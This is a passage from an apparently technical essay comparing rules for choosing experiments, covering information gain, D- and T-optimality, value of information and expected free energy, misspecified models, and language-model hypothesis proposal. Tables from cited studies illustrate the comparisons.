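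Changing the unknown from the parameters to the predictions can make a larger difference. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) ran BALD and EPIG in 11 settings, each time labelling the highest-scoring inputs as a batch. EPIG was more accurate in nine settings, and its average lead over all 11 was 3.2 points. Nearly all of that lead came from five settings, where EPIG was ahead by 4 to 9 points. In the other six, the rules were within 1.3 points of each other. This fits the argument for EPIG, since the rules should agree when most of what can be learned about the parameters also helps with the predictions.

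These tasks all reward good predictions, so they don't test how well information gain finds the right model. Other comparisons do, usually against rules from statistics and chemical engineering.

### Reducing parameter variance

Long before BALD, statisticians planned experiments to make parameter estimates precise. Suppose a model predicts f(x, θ) and every measurement has noise with variance σ². Let g(x) be the list of slopes that say how much the prediction changes when each parameter changes slightly. The information matrix is

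M = sum over measurements of g(x) g(x)ᵀ / σ²

The inverse of the information matrix M approximates the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates. A D-optimal plan maximises the determinant of M, the measure of precision that Hill, Hunter and Wichern used in their 1968 score. Calculating it requires only the slopes of the model's predictions with respect to its parameters and a determinant, with no averaging over possible results.

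For bell-shaped beliefs, the entropy is half the logarithm of the covariance determinant plus a constant, so the gain over parameters is

½ ln (det M after / det M before)

D-optimality and the gain over parameters choose exactly the same plan if the predictions are linear in the parameters, the noise is Gaussian and the agent includes its Gaussian prior in the information matrix M. Under these conditions, the gain from one more measurement is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the variance of the prediction due to the unknown parameters and σ² is the variance of the noise. If σ² is the same for every measurement, the gain is largest for the measurement with the least certain prediction, which uncertainty sampling also chooses.

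The agreement can break down when the model isn't linear. Suppose a signal fades as e^(−kt) and the agent wants to know the rate k. The signal is most sensitive to k at time 1/k, so an agent that relies on its best guess of k = 1 measures at time 1. If k is actually 10, the signal has by then fallen to 0.00005 of its starting value, and the measurement reveals little except that k is large. Expected information gain averages over the plausible rates, which guards against a bad guess but takes more computation.

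D-optimality also assumes that the model is correct. If we assume y is a straight-line function of x, and x can be anything from −1 to 1, the D-optimal plan takes half of the measurements at each end. But a straight line can always pass through the averages at two values of x, so these measurements can't reveal whether the relationship is curved.

### Where the models' predictions differ most

To tell models apart, Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965 to fit each model to the data so far and take the next measurement where their predictions are furthest apart:

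score(x) = [f_1(x, best θ_1) − f_2(x, best θ_2)]²

Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, attribute the rule's popularity mainly to its simplicity. The rule ranks the four tests in the same order as the gain over models, with A first and C second. Box and Hill brought in probabilities because the rule ignores how noisy the measurement is and how uncertain the fitted parameters are. A later rule by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti divides the gap between the two predictions by their variance.

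T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, scores a whole plan. The experimenter treats one model as true, with particular parameter values, and lets the other model fit it as closely as possible:

T(plan) = min over θ_2 of the average over x of [f_1(x, θ_1) − f_2(x, θ_2)]²

In one example, the true curve is y = x² and its rival is a straight line, with x again between −1 and 1. If all the measurements are at the two ends, the flat line y = 1 fits perfectly and T is zero. If half of the measurements are moved to the middle, the best line is y = ½, which misses the curve by ½ at every measured point, so T is ¼, the highest value any plan can reach.

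Hunter and Reiner's rule can reach a similar plan one measurement at a time. When the fitted line is y = 0, the gap is largest at the ends. Measurements there raise the fitted line to y = 1, so the gap becomes largest in the middle.

The main weakness of T-optimality is that it requires specifying the true model and its parameters in advance, which are what the experiment is meant to find. Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018), in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs*, explain that the best plan can be very sensitive to those values. Averaging over a prior makes the plan more robust, but every parameter value in the average adds another comparison, with its own search for the rival model's best fit. An earlier standard algorithm failed with more than five comparisons, while their algorithm handled over 240.

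With more than two models, rules that add up the squared gaps between predictions can favour experiments that only split the models into groups. Suppose four equally likely models with known parameters predict 0, 0, 20 and 20 in one experiment and 0, 8, 16 and 24 in another, in standard deviations of the noise. The squared gaps add up to 1,600 in the first experiment and 1,280 in the second, yet the first provides only 1 bit about the model, while the second provides almost 2 bits and identifies it. Buzzi-Ferraris has defended splitting into groups, arguing that fully separating two groups is better than partly separating many models. That may be true when the noise is large, but the exact information gain over models already accounts for it.

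Olofsson and colleagues propose a score that avoids the problem by replacing the entropy in the gain over models with a different one, −log ∫ p(y)² dy. This entropy has an exact formula when every model's prediction is a bell curve.

### Tests on chemical models

Hoffmann compared several of these rules on thirteen models of the water-gas shift reaction, in which carbon monoxide reacts with steam. Model 1 was the true model in every simulation. The agent started with ten measurements and then chose more, one at a time. The table shows how many measurements it added under each rule before it identified model 1 in 95% of the simulations. A dash means it never reached 95% in the range tested. The first rule ignores the models and spreads the measurements evenly. The last rule uses a lower bound on the information gain about models, and Box and Hill's D is an upper bound on that gain.

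| Noise | Candidate models | Evenly spread | Hunter–Reiner | Buzzi-Ferraris | Box and Hill's D | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 1 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.8% | 1 and 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.8% | 1 and 2 | – | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 12.8% | All thirteen | – | 8 | 7 | – | 6 |
| 51.2% | 1 and 2 | – | 93 | 111 | 109 | 109 |
| 51.2% | Seven of them | – | 107 | 119 | – | 113 |
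| 51.2% | All thirteen | – | – | – | – | 120 |

For models 1 and 6, the starting measurements had already settled the question, so the choice of rule made no difference. Models 1 and 7 were almost as easy, and every rule that used the models' predictions needed one more measurement. The rules differed on the harder problems. Only the lower bound succeeded on all seven rows, and D failed whenever there were many models.

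With 51.2% noise, however, Hunter and Reiner's simple gap was the fastest rule both for two models and for seven. These results are exceptions to Hoffmann's conclusion that the rules that allow for parameter uncertainty outperform it. One possible reason is that those rules have to estimate the parameter uncertainty from the same noisy data, and using a bad estimate may be worse than using none. None of the rules in the table computes the exact information gain over models, so we can't tell from these results how well it would have performed.

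Olofsson and colleagues simulated four models of ammonia synthesis. They used 100 different sets of starting data, each with five measurements, and allowed up to 40 more measurements. If the agent stopped only when a model reached a probability of 99.9%, it identified the right model in 81% of the simulations using Box and Hill's D, 87% using the new entropy score and 2% choosing at random.

Much of the difference between planned and random choice, 87% against 2%, comes from the stopping rule. When the agent stopped according to Akaike weights, which compare how well the models fit with a penalty for extra parameters, random choice succeeded in 73% of the simulations and planned experiments succeeded in all of them. The planned experiments needed about 7 measurements on average, against 21 for the successful random runs. That two-thirds reduction in measurements is a more useful figure than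 87% against 2%.

The quicker stopping rule also led to more wrong choices. In a second problem, with four models of reaction rates and 500 sets of starting data, an agent chose the wrong model in 38% of the simulations when it used Akaike weights both to choose experiments and to decide when to stop. With Box and Hill's D and the stricter probability threshold, it chose the wrong model in 14%, but took an average of 2.6 extra measurements instead of 2.1.

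## How should an agent weigh information against reward?

Most agents want something besides knowledge, such as food or profit, and testing takes time they could spend getting it. In decision theory, an observation's value is how much it improves the agent's decisions. Active inference instead adds information gain to the agent's preferences in a single score, the expected free energy. The two approaches can give different answers, because a result can be informative without changing what the agent should do.

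### The value of information

The value of information is the expected reward of deciding after seeing a test's result y, minus the expected reward of deciding without it:

Value(test) = average over y of [max over d of E(reward | d, y)] − max over d of E(reward | d)

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) traces the value of information to Howard's 1966 work on perfect information and to Raiffa and Schlaifer, who extended it to imperfect observations. This value is never negative, because an agent can always ignore the information.

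Suppose an agent can run one of the four earlier tests and then wins a prize if it correctly names the model, the parameter or both. The table shows its chance of winning.

| Prize for naming | No test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The parameter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A different test is best for each prize. If the prize is 100 coins for naming the model, the agent should pay up to 40 coins for test A and nothing for test B, although B has the higher total information gain. If there is no prize, the agent should pay nothing for any test.

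Like one-step information gain, this score can be short-sighted. It assigns no value to a second use of the 90%-accurate circuit tester, although two more reports would raise the chance of a correct guess from 90% to 97.2%.

### The Bayes-optimal plan

An agent avoids that mistake if it plans all its remaining actions, taking into account how each result would change its later choices. Let b be the agent's current beliefs and b′ its beliefs after seeing y. The best expected total reward is then

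V(b) = max over a of { E(reward | b, a) + average over y of V(b′) }

This is the Bayes-optimal plan. It contains no separate reward for information, which counts only through the later term V(b′).

For example, suppose a familiar button wins 60% of the time. A new button either always wins or always loses, with even odds. With one press left, the agent should use the familiar button. With two left, it should try the new one first, because it can switch back if it loses. That gives 1.3 expected wins, compared with 1.2 from pressing the familiar button twice. With ten presses left, the figures are 7.7 and 6. The first press of the new button gives the agent the same information in every case, but that information is worth more when more presses remain.

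The difficulty is computation, because the agent needs a value for every set of beliefs it might come to hold, and there are usually far too many to compute. A bonus for information is one way to get sensible exploration without that calculation.

### Expected free energy

Active inference describes what an agent wants by a probability distribution over outcomes, p̃(y), which gives preferred outcomes a higher probability. The expected free energy of an action compares the agent's predictions, q, with these preferences:

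G(a) = average over s and y of [ln q(s | a) − ln p̃(y, s)]

Here s is everything the agent is unsure about. The usual next step is to write p̃(y, s) as p̃(y) × q(s | y, a), so that preferences apply only to outcomes. Substituting this gives

G(a) = −average of ln p̃(y) − average over y of KL(q(s | y, a) ‖ q(s | a))

The first term is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers, and the second subtracts the expected information gain. The agent picks the action with the lowest G, so it seeks both preferred outcomes and information.

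The same quantity has another common form:

G(a) = KL(q(y | a) ‖ p̃(y)) + average over s of H[q(y | s)]

These terms are risk, the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes, and ambiguity, the noise that would remain if the agent knew s. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where the observations are clearest.

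*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) splits the information gain in this kind of score into separate terms for hidden states and parameters.

### What sets the exchange rate

The scale of the preferences sets the weight between information and preference in G, although the formula has no explicit weight. If r(y) is the reward for outcome y, the designer can set p̃(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), where τ is the temperature. One nat of information is then worth τ units of reward.

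Suppose an agent prefers winning to losing by 3 nats, so p̃ makes winning about 20 times as probable as losing. Settling a question with two equally likely answers gives 0.693 nats of information, so the agent values it as much as a 23-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning.

If the agent can win a prize for naming the model, its choice between tests A and C depends on this scale. C provides 0.194 nats more total information, but the chance of winning is 0.15 higher with A. If the agent counts the information from the test but not from learning whether it won, it picks C when winning is worth less than about 1.3 nats and A when it is worth more. An agent that uses the value of information picks A however small the prize is.

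The three-ball agent didn't have to weigh information against reward while it was learning, because it ignored reward until it had committed to a rule. Wei describes an older planner for robots that also switched modes, reducing its uncertainty when that was high and pursuing its goal otherwise. Such an agent needs a threshold for switching instead of a weight on information.

### Exploring for states or for parameters

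*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) simulates a rat in a T-shaped maze to separate two reasons for exploring. One arm always holds a small reward, and the other holds either a large reward or nothing, with a probability the rat has to learn. Expected information gain about this parameter gives the rat a reason to try the risky arm.

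When the true probability was 50%, the simulated rat mostly explored the risky arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. At 75%, it kept choosing the risky arm. Without information gain about parameters, a rat that almost always took the highest-scoring option never discovered that the risky arm was better, though a rat that chose more randomly eventually did.

In another version, the risky arm gave a reward 75% of the time in one context and 25% in the other. The context was a hidden state, but the rat could check a cue before choosing an arm. It checked the cue on every trial when the context changed at random between trials, but stopped checking after about a third of the 32 trials when the context stayed the same. When its choices did not take into account information gain about hidden states, the rat ignored the cue and kept choosing the safe arm.

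Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared a rat that explored only to learn about parameters, one that explored only to learn about hidden states and one that explored at random. The parameter explorer earned the most reward when there was no cue and the risky arm was good, and the state explorer earned the most when the context kept changing. When the context was stable, both did better than the random explorer. This is good evidence that the two kinds of information gain lead to different behaviour, but weaker evidence that an agent needs either one.

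In the cue task, the rat's preferences were 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for nothing. If only the final outcome counts, checking the cue and then choosing the better arm is worth 2.25 on average, compared with 2 for going straight to the safe arm. A Bayes-optimal rat with the same preferences would therefore check the cue without a bonus for information. The simulated rat needed the bonus because it didn't plan for how the cue would change its next choice.

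In the first task, the risky arm is worth 1 on average at even odds, so the rat needs a gain of more than 1 nat to prefer it to the safe arm. A yes-or-no result can provide at most 0.693 nats, and with the starting counts of 0.25 the exact gain is 0.43. If the rat scored only the next outcome, its strong early preference for the risky arm required more than twice the exact gain. The approximation that overstates gains at low counts gives exactly 1 nat here.

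In their published comments, the *eLife* reviewers asked how much the results depended on the starting counts and preferences. They also objected that the simulations had little connection to data that could prove the model wrong, and that the paper didn't compare it with rival models. Schwartenbeck and colleagues replied that scoring "nothing" as 0 instead of −2 left the general behaviour unchanged. But a score of 0 makes the two arms equally attractive at even odds, so any information gain would tip the choice. The team also added a discussion of animal experiments and other models. One reviewer was largely satisfied, but the other still thought the model made no falsifiable predictions.

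One testable prediction is that information and reward simply add up, so a larger reward shouldn't make information more attractive. But in a 2015 experiment by Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, when the amounts of water were larger, monkeys cared more about learning in advance which reward they would get. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this by assuming that choices become less random as the stakes rise, but they introduced that assumption to fit a known result.

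The same kind of experiment casts doubt on the value of information as a description of how animals choose. In some studies, pigeons preferred two food pellets with an advance signal to three without one, although the signal couldn't help them get more food. They may have enjoyed the anticipation, so this isn't clear evidence that they valued the information itself.

### Learning to swing a pendulum

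In the maze simulations, the agent started with most of its model. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tested the score on agents that had to learn from scratch how their surroundings work. The four tasks were swinging a pendulum upright, driving an underpowered car up a hill, raising the tip of a two-part pendulum (the acrobot) and balancing a pole on a cart. The reward was almost flat except near the goal, so it could not guide the agent until the agent had found the goal once.

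The agent used neural networks to predict its next state and observation. It kept a probability distribution over only the weights in each network's last layer, which gave it a formula for the information gain at each step. It planned 40 steps ahead, adjusted the plan to lower the plan's expected free energy, then took one action and planned again.

The table shows the percentage of time each agent spent in the goal region in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. PETS is an established planner that predicts outcomes with several networks. Its bonus rewards disagreement between the networks and uses the best weight for each task.

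| Task | Expected free energy | Same agent, no information gains | PETS | PETS with bonus | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 32 |
| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 42 | 5 |

The pendulum gives the clearest evidence that the information gains help. Without them, every plan the agent could imagine looked equally good while the goal was more than 40 steps away, so it stayed near the start. On the cart-pole, random movements often brought the pole upright, so the agent found the goal without deliberately exploring. When rewards increased steadily towards the goal, the agent without information gains succeeded in all ten runs on both tasks.

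The mountain car result is weak evidence about control, because a car that passes the hilltop tends to stay in the goal region. Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successful runs and changed the measure afterwards, but the counts support most of the same conclusions. Measured by successful runs, the lead over PETS with a bonus is statistically significant on the mountain car, after ten extra runs, but not on the acrobot.

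The balance between information and reward did not need precise tuning. The preferences separated the goal from everything else by about 7 nats per step. On three of the tasks, the agent succeeded in all six runs at this scale, and also when the information gains had a tenth of the weight. With ten times the weight, some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal, and only four of six runs succeeded on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole. The best bonus weights for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change in larger problems, because the information gains grow with the number of dimensions and the preferences don't.

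By the tenth episode on the pendulum, the information terms added only about 0.03 nats per step, so the preferences dominated. This is desirable, but the model assumes the same noise everywhere, so the tasks don't test whether the agent would be drawn to noise. Like Waldeck's planner, this planner overcounts the information from repeated visits. The agent learned only parameters, because it had no rival models to choose between.

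### Does the sum follow from a deeper principle?

Researchers in active inference often present expected free energy as the natural extension of variational free energy, the quantity an agent minimises when it learns, to future observations. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it isn't. They keep the form of variational free energy and average over future results:

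F(a) = average over s and y of [ln q(s | y, a) − ln p̃(y, s)]

F differs from G only in using the posterior, q(s | y, a), in place of the prior, q(s | a). G equals F minus the expected information gain, so the reward for information comes from the choice to subtract that term. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that F discourages exploration, but that depends on how the preferences enter. If p̃(y, s) is p̃(y) × q(s | y, a), as above, F is just the preference term, which neither rewards nor penalises information. Their main point about the subtraction holds either way.

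One proposal is to minimise the divergence between predicted and preferred futures, KL(q(y, s | a) ‖ p̃(y, s)). This objective has a clear meaning and includes the information gain, but it also rewards noise. With flat preferences, it ranks actions by how unpredictable their results are, so an agent would choose the fair coin over test C.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues found a related gap. All the common forms of expected free energy follow from risk over observations plus ambiguity, but nobody had rigorously justified that starting point. A version with preferences over states has a rigorous justification, but only two of the four forms they examined follow from it. The derivation also rules out some preferences. For instance, an agent can't consistently have a preferred distribution in which the 90% tester reports "wired" 99% of the time, because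 no belief about the lamp implies that rate.

Some replies start from physics. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives behaviour that looks as if it minimises expected cost and maximises expected information gain. Da Costa and colleagues obtain expected free energy by assuming a "precise agent", one whose observations and actions are fully determined by the state of its surroundings. Wei notes that whether real environments satisfy this kind of assumption is still an open question. Even if they do, a description of how such systems behave doesn't show that an engineer should build an agent that chooses actions by expected free energy.

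Other replies recast the sum of reward and information gain as ordinary inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) argues that agents should choose actions by inference instead of a separately engineered search. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning with expected free energy amounts to minimising variational free energy with added entropy terms. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions that left out some of these terms. The result shows how to compute the plan by inference, which matters because a careless factorisation can remove the information gain about parameters. But the entropy terms that reward information are still additions, so the result doesn't explain why an agent should value information that much relative to reward.

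### Paying for useless knowledge

In the button example, suppose a win is worth 4 nats and only one press is left. The familiar button scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while the new one scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.693 = 2.693. The agent therefore presses the new button, which is less likely to win, even though it has no later press in which to use what it learns.

This kind of waste usually fades when the unknown is a model or a parameter, because the agent runs out of things to learn, but it may never fade when the unknown is a hidden state that keeps changing. If a lamp behind a door switches on and off at random, each look can provide another 0.693 nats of information, even if nothing the agent wants depends on the lamp.

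Making a win worth more than 6.93 nats corrects the agent's choice on the last press but creates another problem if the agent compares fixed sequences of actions, as standard active inference does. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that such sequences don't represent how later actions would change after different observations. With a win worth 10 nats and two presses left, pressing the familiar button twice scores 12 and trying each button once scores 11.69, so the agent never tries the new button, although it should.

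A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, does plan for how it will react. With a win worth 10 nats, it tries the new button when two presses are left and avoids it when only one is, as the Bayes-optimal plan does. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, with known transition probabilities and exact inference, the recursive scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps as the temperature approaches zero, while the standard scheme does so only one step ahead. In that limit, however, information gain affects the choice only by breaking ties.

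Wei views the standard scheme more favourably, and argues that the bonus partly makes up for the failure to plan for future observations. Wei proves that the bonus lowers an upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal plan. But lowering that limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has an expected information gain of at least 2 nats, which is impossible for an action with seven or fewer possible results.

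The same reading is a reason not to add the bonus to the recursive scheme, which already includes the value of information in its plan, so the bonus would count it twice. An agent whose only goal is reward should leave the bonus out if it can plan this way. If it can't, the bonus is a useful substitute, as on the pendulum, provided that its scale suits the task. An agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake, like Lindley's experimenter, has a reason to keep the bonus however well it plans.

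## What if the right model is not among the candidates?

The gain over models measures how well a test should separate the models on the agent's list, not whether any of them is right. If none is right, statisticians call the list misspecified, and the agent can become certain of a wrong model by choosing tests that separate the models well.

### Certain of a wrong model

Suppose the newcomer finds a dial with three positions and considers two models. Under the "rising" model, turning the dial up makes the lamp more likely to light. Under the "flat" model, the dial does nothing. Neither model has unknown parameters, and each starts with a probability of 50%. In fact, the lamp always lights when the dial is in the middle.

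| Position | Rising model | Flat model | Truth | Gain over models (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.147 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| High | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0.147 |

An agent that chooses by the gain over models never tries the middle position. Suppose it runs 20 tests at the other two positions, and 18 give the result that is more likely under the rising model. The odds for "rising" are then about 1,570 to 1. The agent has less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty left, so it would treat the question as settled. If it had run ten tests at the middle position, the lamp would have lit every time, a result with a probability of 1 in 1,024 under either model.

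Which wrong model the agent comes to favour can also depend on the tests it runs. If the rising model gave the middle position a 40% chance of lighting the lamp, 20 tests there would favour "flat" by 87 to 1. As data accumulate, belief usually concentrates on the candidate whose predictions diverge least from the truth, averaged over the tests the agent ran.

### When chosen data mislead more than random data

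The same thing happens with parameters. Suppose an agent fits a straight line to data from the curve y = x², with x between −1 and 1. The D-optimal plan puts half the measurements at each end, which gives the line y = 1 no matter how many measurements the agent takes. Measurements at random points lead to y = 1/3. Over the whole range, the average squared error is 0.533 for y = 1 and 0.089 for y = 1/3, so the D-optimal data produce six times the error.

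Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each. The true curve was quadratic, and the agent fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. When the agent fitted a quadratic or a cubic, choosing measurements by expected information gain reduced the prediction error faster than choosing them at random, and both methods ended with the same error. When it fitted a straight line, choosing by expected information gain led to worse predictions than random choice. The harm was greater when the true curve was further from any straight line.

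In this kind of model, the most informative points don't depend on the results, so the agent would have picked the same points whether its model was right or wrong.

In a second simulation, simulated people chose between a gamble and no change in money. The agent assumed that they followed a simple form of expected utility theory, weighting each payoff by its actual probability. When they did, selecting gambles by information gain worked faster than selecting them at random. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which adds loss aversion and distorted probabilities, gambles selected by information gain led to systematically worse predictions than random ones.

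Sloman and colleagues found that a simple fix is to assume more noise than there is. In the curve-fitting task, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 removed the disadvantage. The improvement was nearly as large when they kept the measurement points chosen under the lower assumed noise and changed only the analysis. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from how the agent interpreted its data rather than from where it measured.

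I expect that much of that improvement comes from the scoring alone. The log loss used to score predictions divides the squared error by the assumed noise variance, so assuming ten times the standard deviation makes the penalty for the same error a hundredth as large. The fitted line may still be badly wrong, although the agent is less confident about it. The agent also draws weaker conclusions from the same amount of data, which is a waste if the model was nearly right.

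### Robust scores and what they cost

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of test as a game against an adversary. The adversary can change how the data arise, within a fixed divergence from the agent's model, and the agent looks for tests that remain informative in the worst case. The solution also changes how the agent updates its beliefs:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α

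Here α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means less trust in the model. With α = 0.5, two "wired" reports from the 90% tester count as one, so even odds rise to 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1.

In 10,000 simulated experiments with a straight-line model and heavier-tailed noise than the agent assumed, the best value of α lowered the error in the parameters only from 0.257 to 0.247. In a test of two versions of a product, where people's responses varied more than the model allowed, the error fell by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071. But the agent has to set α before it sees any data, and the gain from every test approaches 0 as α does.

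A cautious score can also lead to odd experiments. With 100 people to divide between the two versions, the standard score assigned 41 to version A. With α at 0.147 or below, the robust score assigned everyone to version B, which lowered the average error but would be poorly suited to comparing the versions.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a loss function that gives less weight to suspicious results, and define a matching information gain. In one task, they choose when to take a blood sample from each of five patients to learn how a drug moves through the body. The table shows the mismatch between the predicted and true distributions of drug measurements (lower is better), averaged over 100 runs. For the "outliers" column, each sample had a 50% chance of being corrupted.

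| Updating | Choice of sampling times | Model right | Outliers | Wrong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard gain | 0.111 | 0.516 | 0.237 |
| Robust | Random | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.280 |
| Robust | Standard gain | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.240 |
| Robust | Robust gain | 0.348 | 0.367 | 0.204 |

Choosing times by the robust gain improved results more than robust updating alone did. But when the model was right, the robust method had three times the mismatch of the standard method. It also took about 25% longer to run, and its performance depended on a learning rate that the experimenter has to pick in advance.

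Which method is better again depends on the measure. The standard method had lower root mean squared error in all three columns (1.92 against 3.03 for outliers). Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the mismatch because it compares whole distributions. That is reasonable, but someone who needs a single best guess might prefer the standard method.

These tests covered outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but not cases where the model's formula is wrong. Robust updating has a further drawback in those cases, because an agent that discounts surprising results also discounts the evidence that it is missing a model.

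*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) tests models with the wrong formula. It multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first gives more weight to measurements that resemble the cases the agent will later have to predict. The second gives more weight to points where the error from having little data should offset the error built into the model. When a straight line was fitted to a quadratic curve with ten measurements, choosing them by the standard gain gave worse predictions than choosing them at random. Including the first factor gave better predictions than either method, and adding the second gave the best.

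In that last result, the second factor must have helped by bringing the fitted line closer to the best straight line. Offsetting errors can't explain the result. Over the whole range of cases to predict, the best line's errors are uncorrelated with the difference between it and any other straight line, so the two kinds of error cannot cancel on average. Offsetting could still matter for curved models.

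This method requires knowing which cases the agent will have to predict, and Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to tune its settings. With a cubic curve and too little weight on resemblance, it did worse than random choice. It also doesn't protect against bad data. When Barlas and colleagues tried it on a straight-line problem with outliers, its mismatch was 0.721, compared with 0.548 for the standard gain.

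### Growing a model and pruning it

Robust scores limit the damage from a wrong model, but replacing that model requires a new candidate. The simplest way to get one is to add a free parameter to an existing model.

Suppose the agent with the dial adds a third model after its 20 tests and gives it a probability of 1%. This model matches "rising" at the low and high positions but has an unknown probability for the middle, with Dirichlet counts of (1,1). Like the other two models, it predicts 50% for the first test in the middle, so the one-step gain over models there is still zero. The gain over parameters is 0.279 bits times the model's 1% probability, or about 0.0028 bits. Another test at the low or high position has a total gain of about 0.0005 bits. The agent therefore tries the middle next if it uses the total gain, but not if it uses only the gain over models.

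If the lamp lights in all n tests in the middle, the odds of the new model against "rising" are multiplied by 2ⁿ/(n + 1). After ten tests that factor is 93, which raises the new model's probability from 1% to 48%. After 14 tests the probability is 92%.

If the lamp had lit in only five of the ten tests, the evidence would have favoured the simpler model by 2.7 to 1, and the agent could have removed the extra parameter again. This kind of pruning takes little computation with Bayesian model reduction, but there is no such shortcut for growing a model. A larger model can predict results that the old one ruled out, so the agent can't score it from the old model's fitted beliefs and has to go back to the data.

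Friston and colleagues' agent can only prune one large table down to one of 81 rules fixed before the game, so it could never commit to a rule outside that set.

An agent also has to decide which fixed parts of its model to let vary. Sloman and colleagues suggest running some experiments with a flexible model, such as a Gaussian process, which can fit almost any smooth curve. A person can then use the result to write a better specific model. The flexible model can reveal a bump in the curve, but it is a poor final model because its own parameters usually have no scientific meaning.

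### Searching over formulas

When the candidates are equations, a program can generate them by combining variables, constants and operations, and keep those that fit the data well without being too complicated. This is called symbolic regression. Experiments then have to distinguish between the remaining equations.

Clarkson, Cornelio and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Symbolic Discovery*, tested that second step on an equation from Feynman's physics lectures:

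E = ¼ m (ω² + ω₀²) z²

The agent had three candidate forms. The correct one added the two frequencies ω and ω₀, another multiplied them, and the third added ω and z instead. The constant and the four exponents were unknown in each. The choice of experiment matters. For example, if the exponents are positive and ω₀ is set close to zero, both wrong forms predict almost no energy, while the correct one can still predict plenty.

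Over 20 trials, the average probability of the correct form reached essentially 100% after 12 measurements when the noise was small. With more noise, it was still slightly below 100% after 18. This is a useful check of the method, but the correct form was among the candidates from the start, and the program did not invent any formulas.

Clarkson and colleagues chose the measurement with the least predictable result. When noise is constant, this maximises the total information gain about models and parameters, as in Borth's criterion, although they described it as equivalent to maximising the gain about models alone. Their agent was therefore learning exponents as well as structure, which may be what a scientist wants.

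### Hypotheses from a language model

A language model can propose candidates that nobody listed in advance, including ones based on knowledge of the subject. A separate program can then work out how well each candidate predicts the data and which experiment to run next. Yuh and colleagues' equation-finding system divides the work this way.

BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues used to raise language models' success rate at Twenty Questions, does the same for guesses about a person. Earlier methods with this structure assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer exactly, so they would favour questions like the one about thrash metal.

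BED-LLM's filter removes people who don't fit the earlier answers, so it can remove the right person if an answer is wrong. If each of 20 answers has an independent 10% chance of error, a strict filter would remove the right person in about 88% of games, and asking the language model for more names would not bring that person back. Lowering a hypothesis's probability after a mismatch is safer than deleting it.

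*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with ten simulated environments based on scientific models. An agent chooses experiments, sees the results and proposes a theory. The benchmark scores the experiments by their expected information gain, and the theory by how well a second agent predicts new results after the first agent explains the theory to it. The language models tested in early 2025 struggled with both parts, but those results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

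The experiment score is also limited because it measures only the information gained about the parameters of the true model, which the agent doesn't know. An experiment that only separates the true model from a plausible wrong one, like test A of the four tests, would score zero. An agent could therefore make good progress towards the right theory and still get a poor score for its experiments.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses seven of the ten environments and writes each candidate as a short probabilistic program. It leaves out two environments in which a language model plays the people being studied, because those environments have no underlying mechanism to discover. One baseline is a language model that uses data from the experiments the full system chose to predict results without an explicit model. Because both see the same data, comparing them isolates the value of an explicit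 model.

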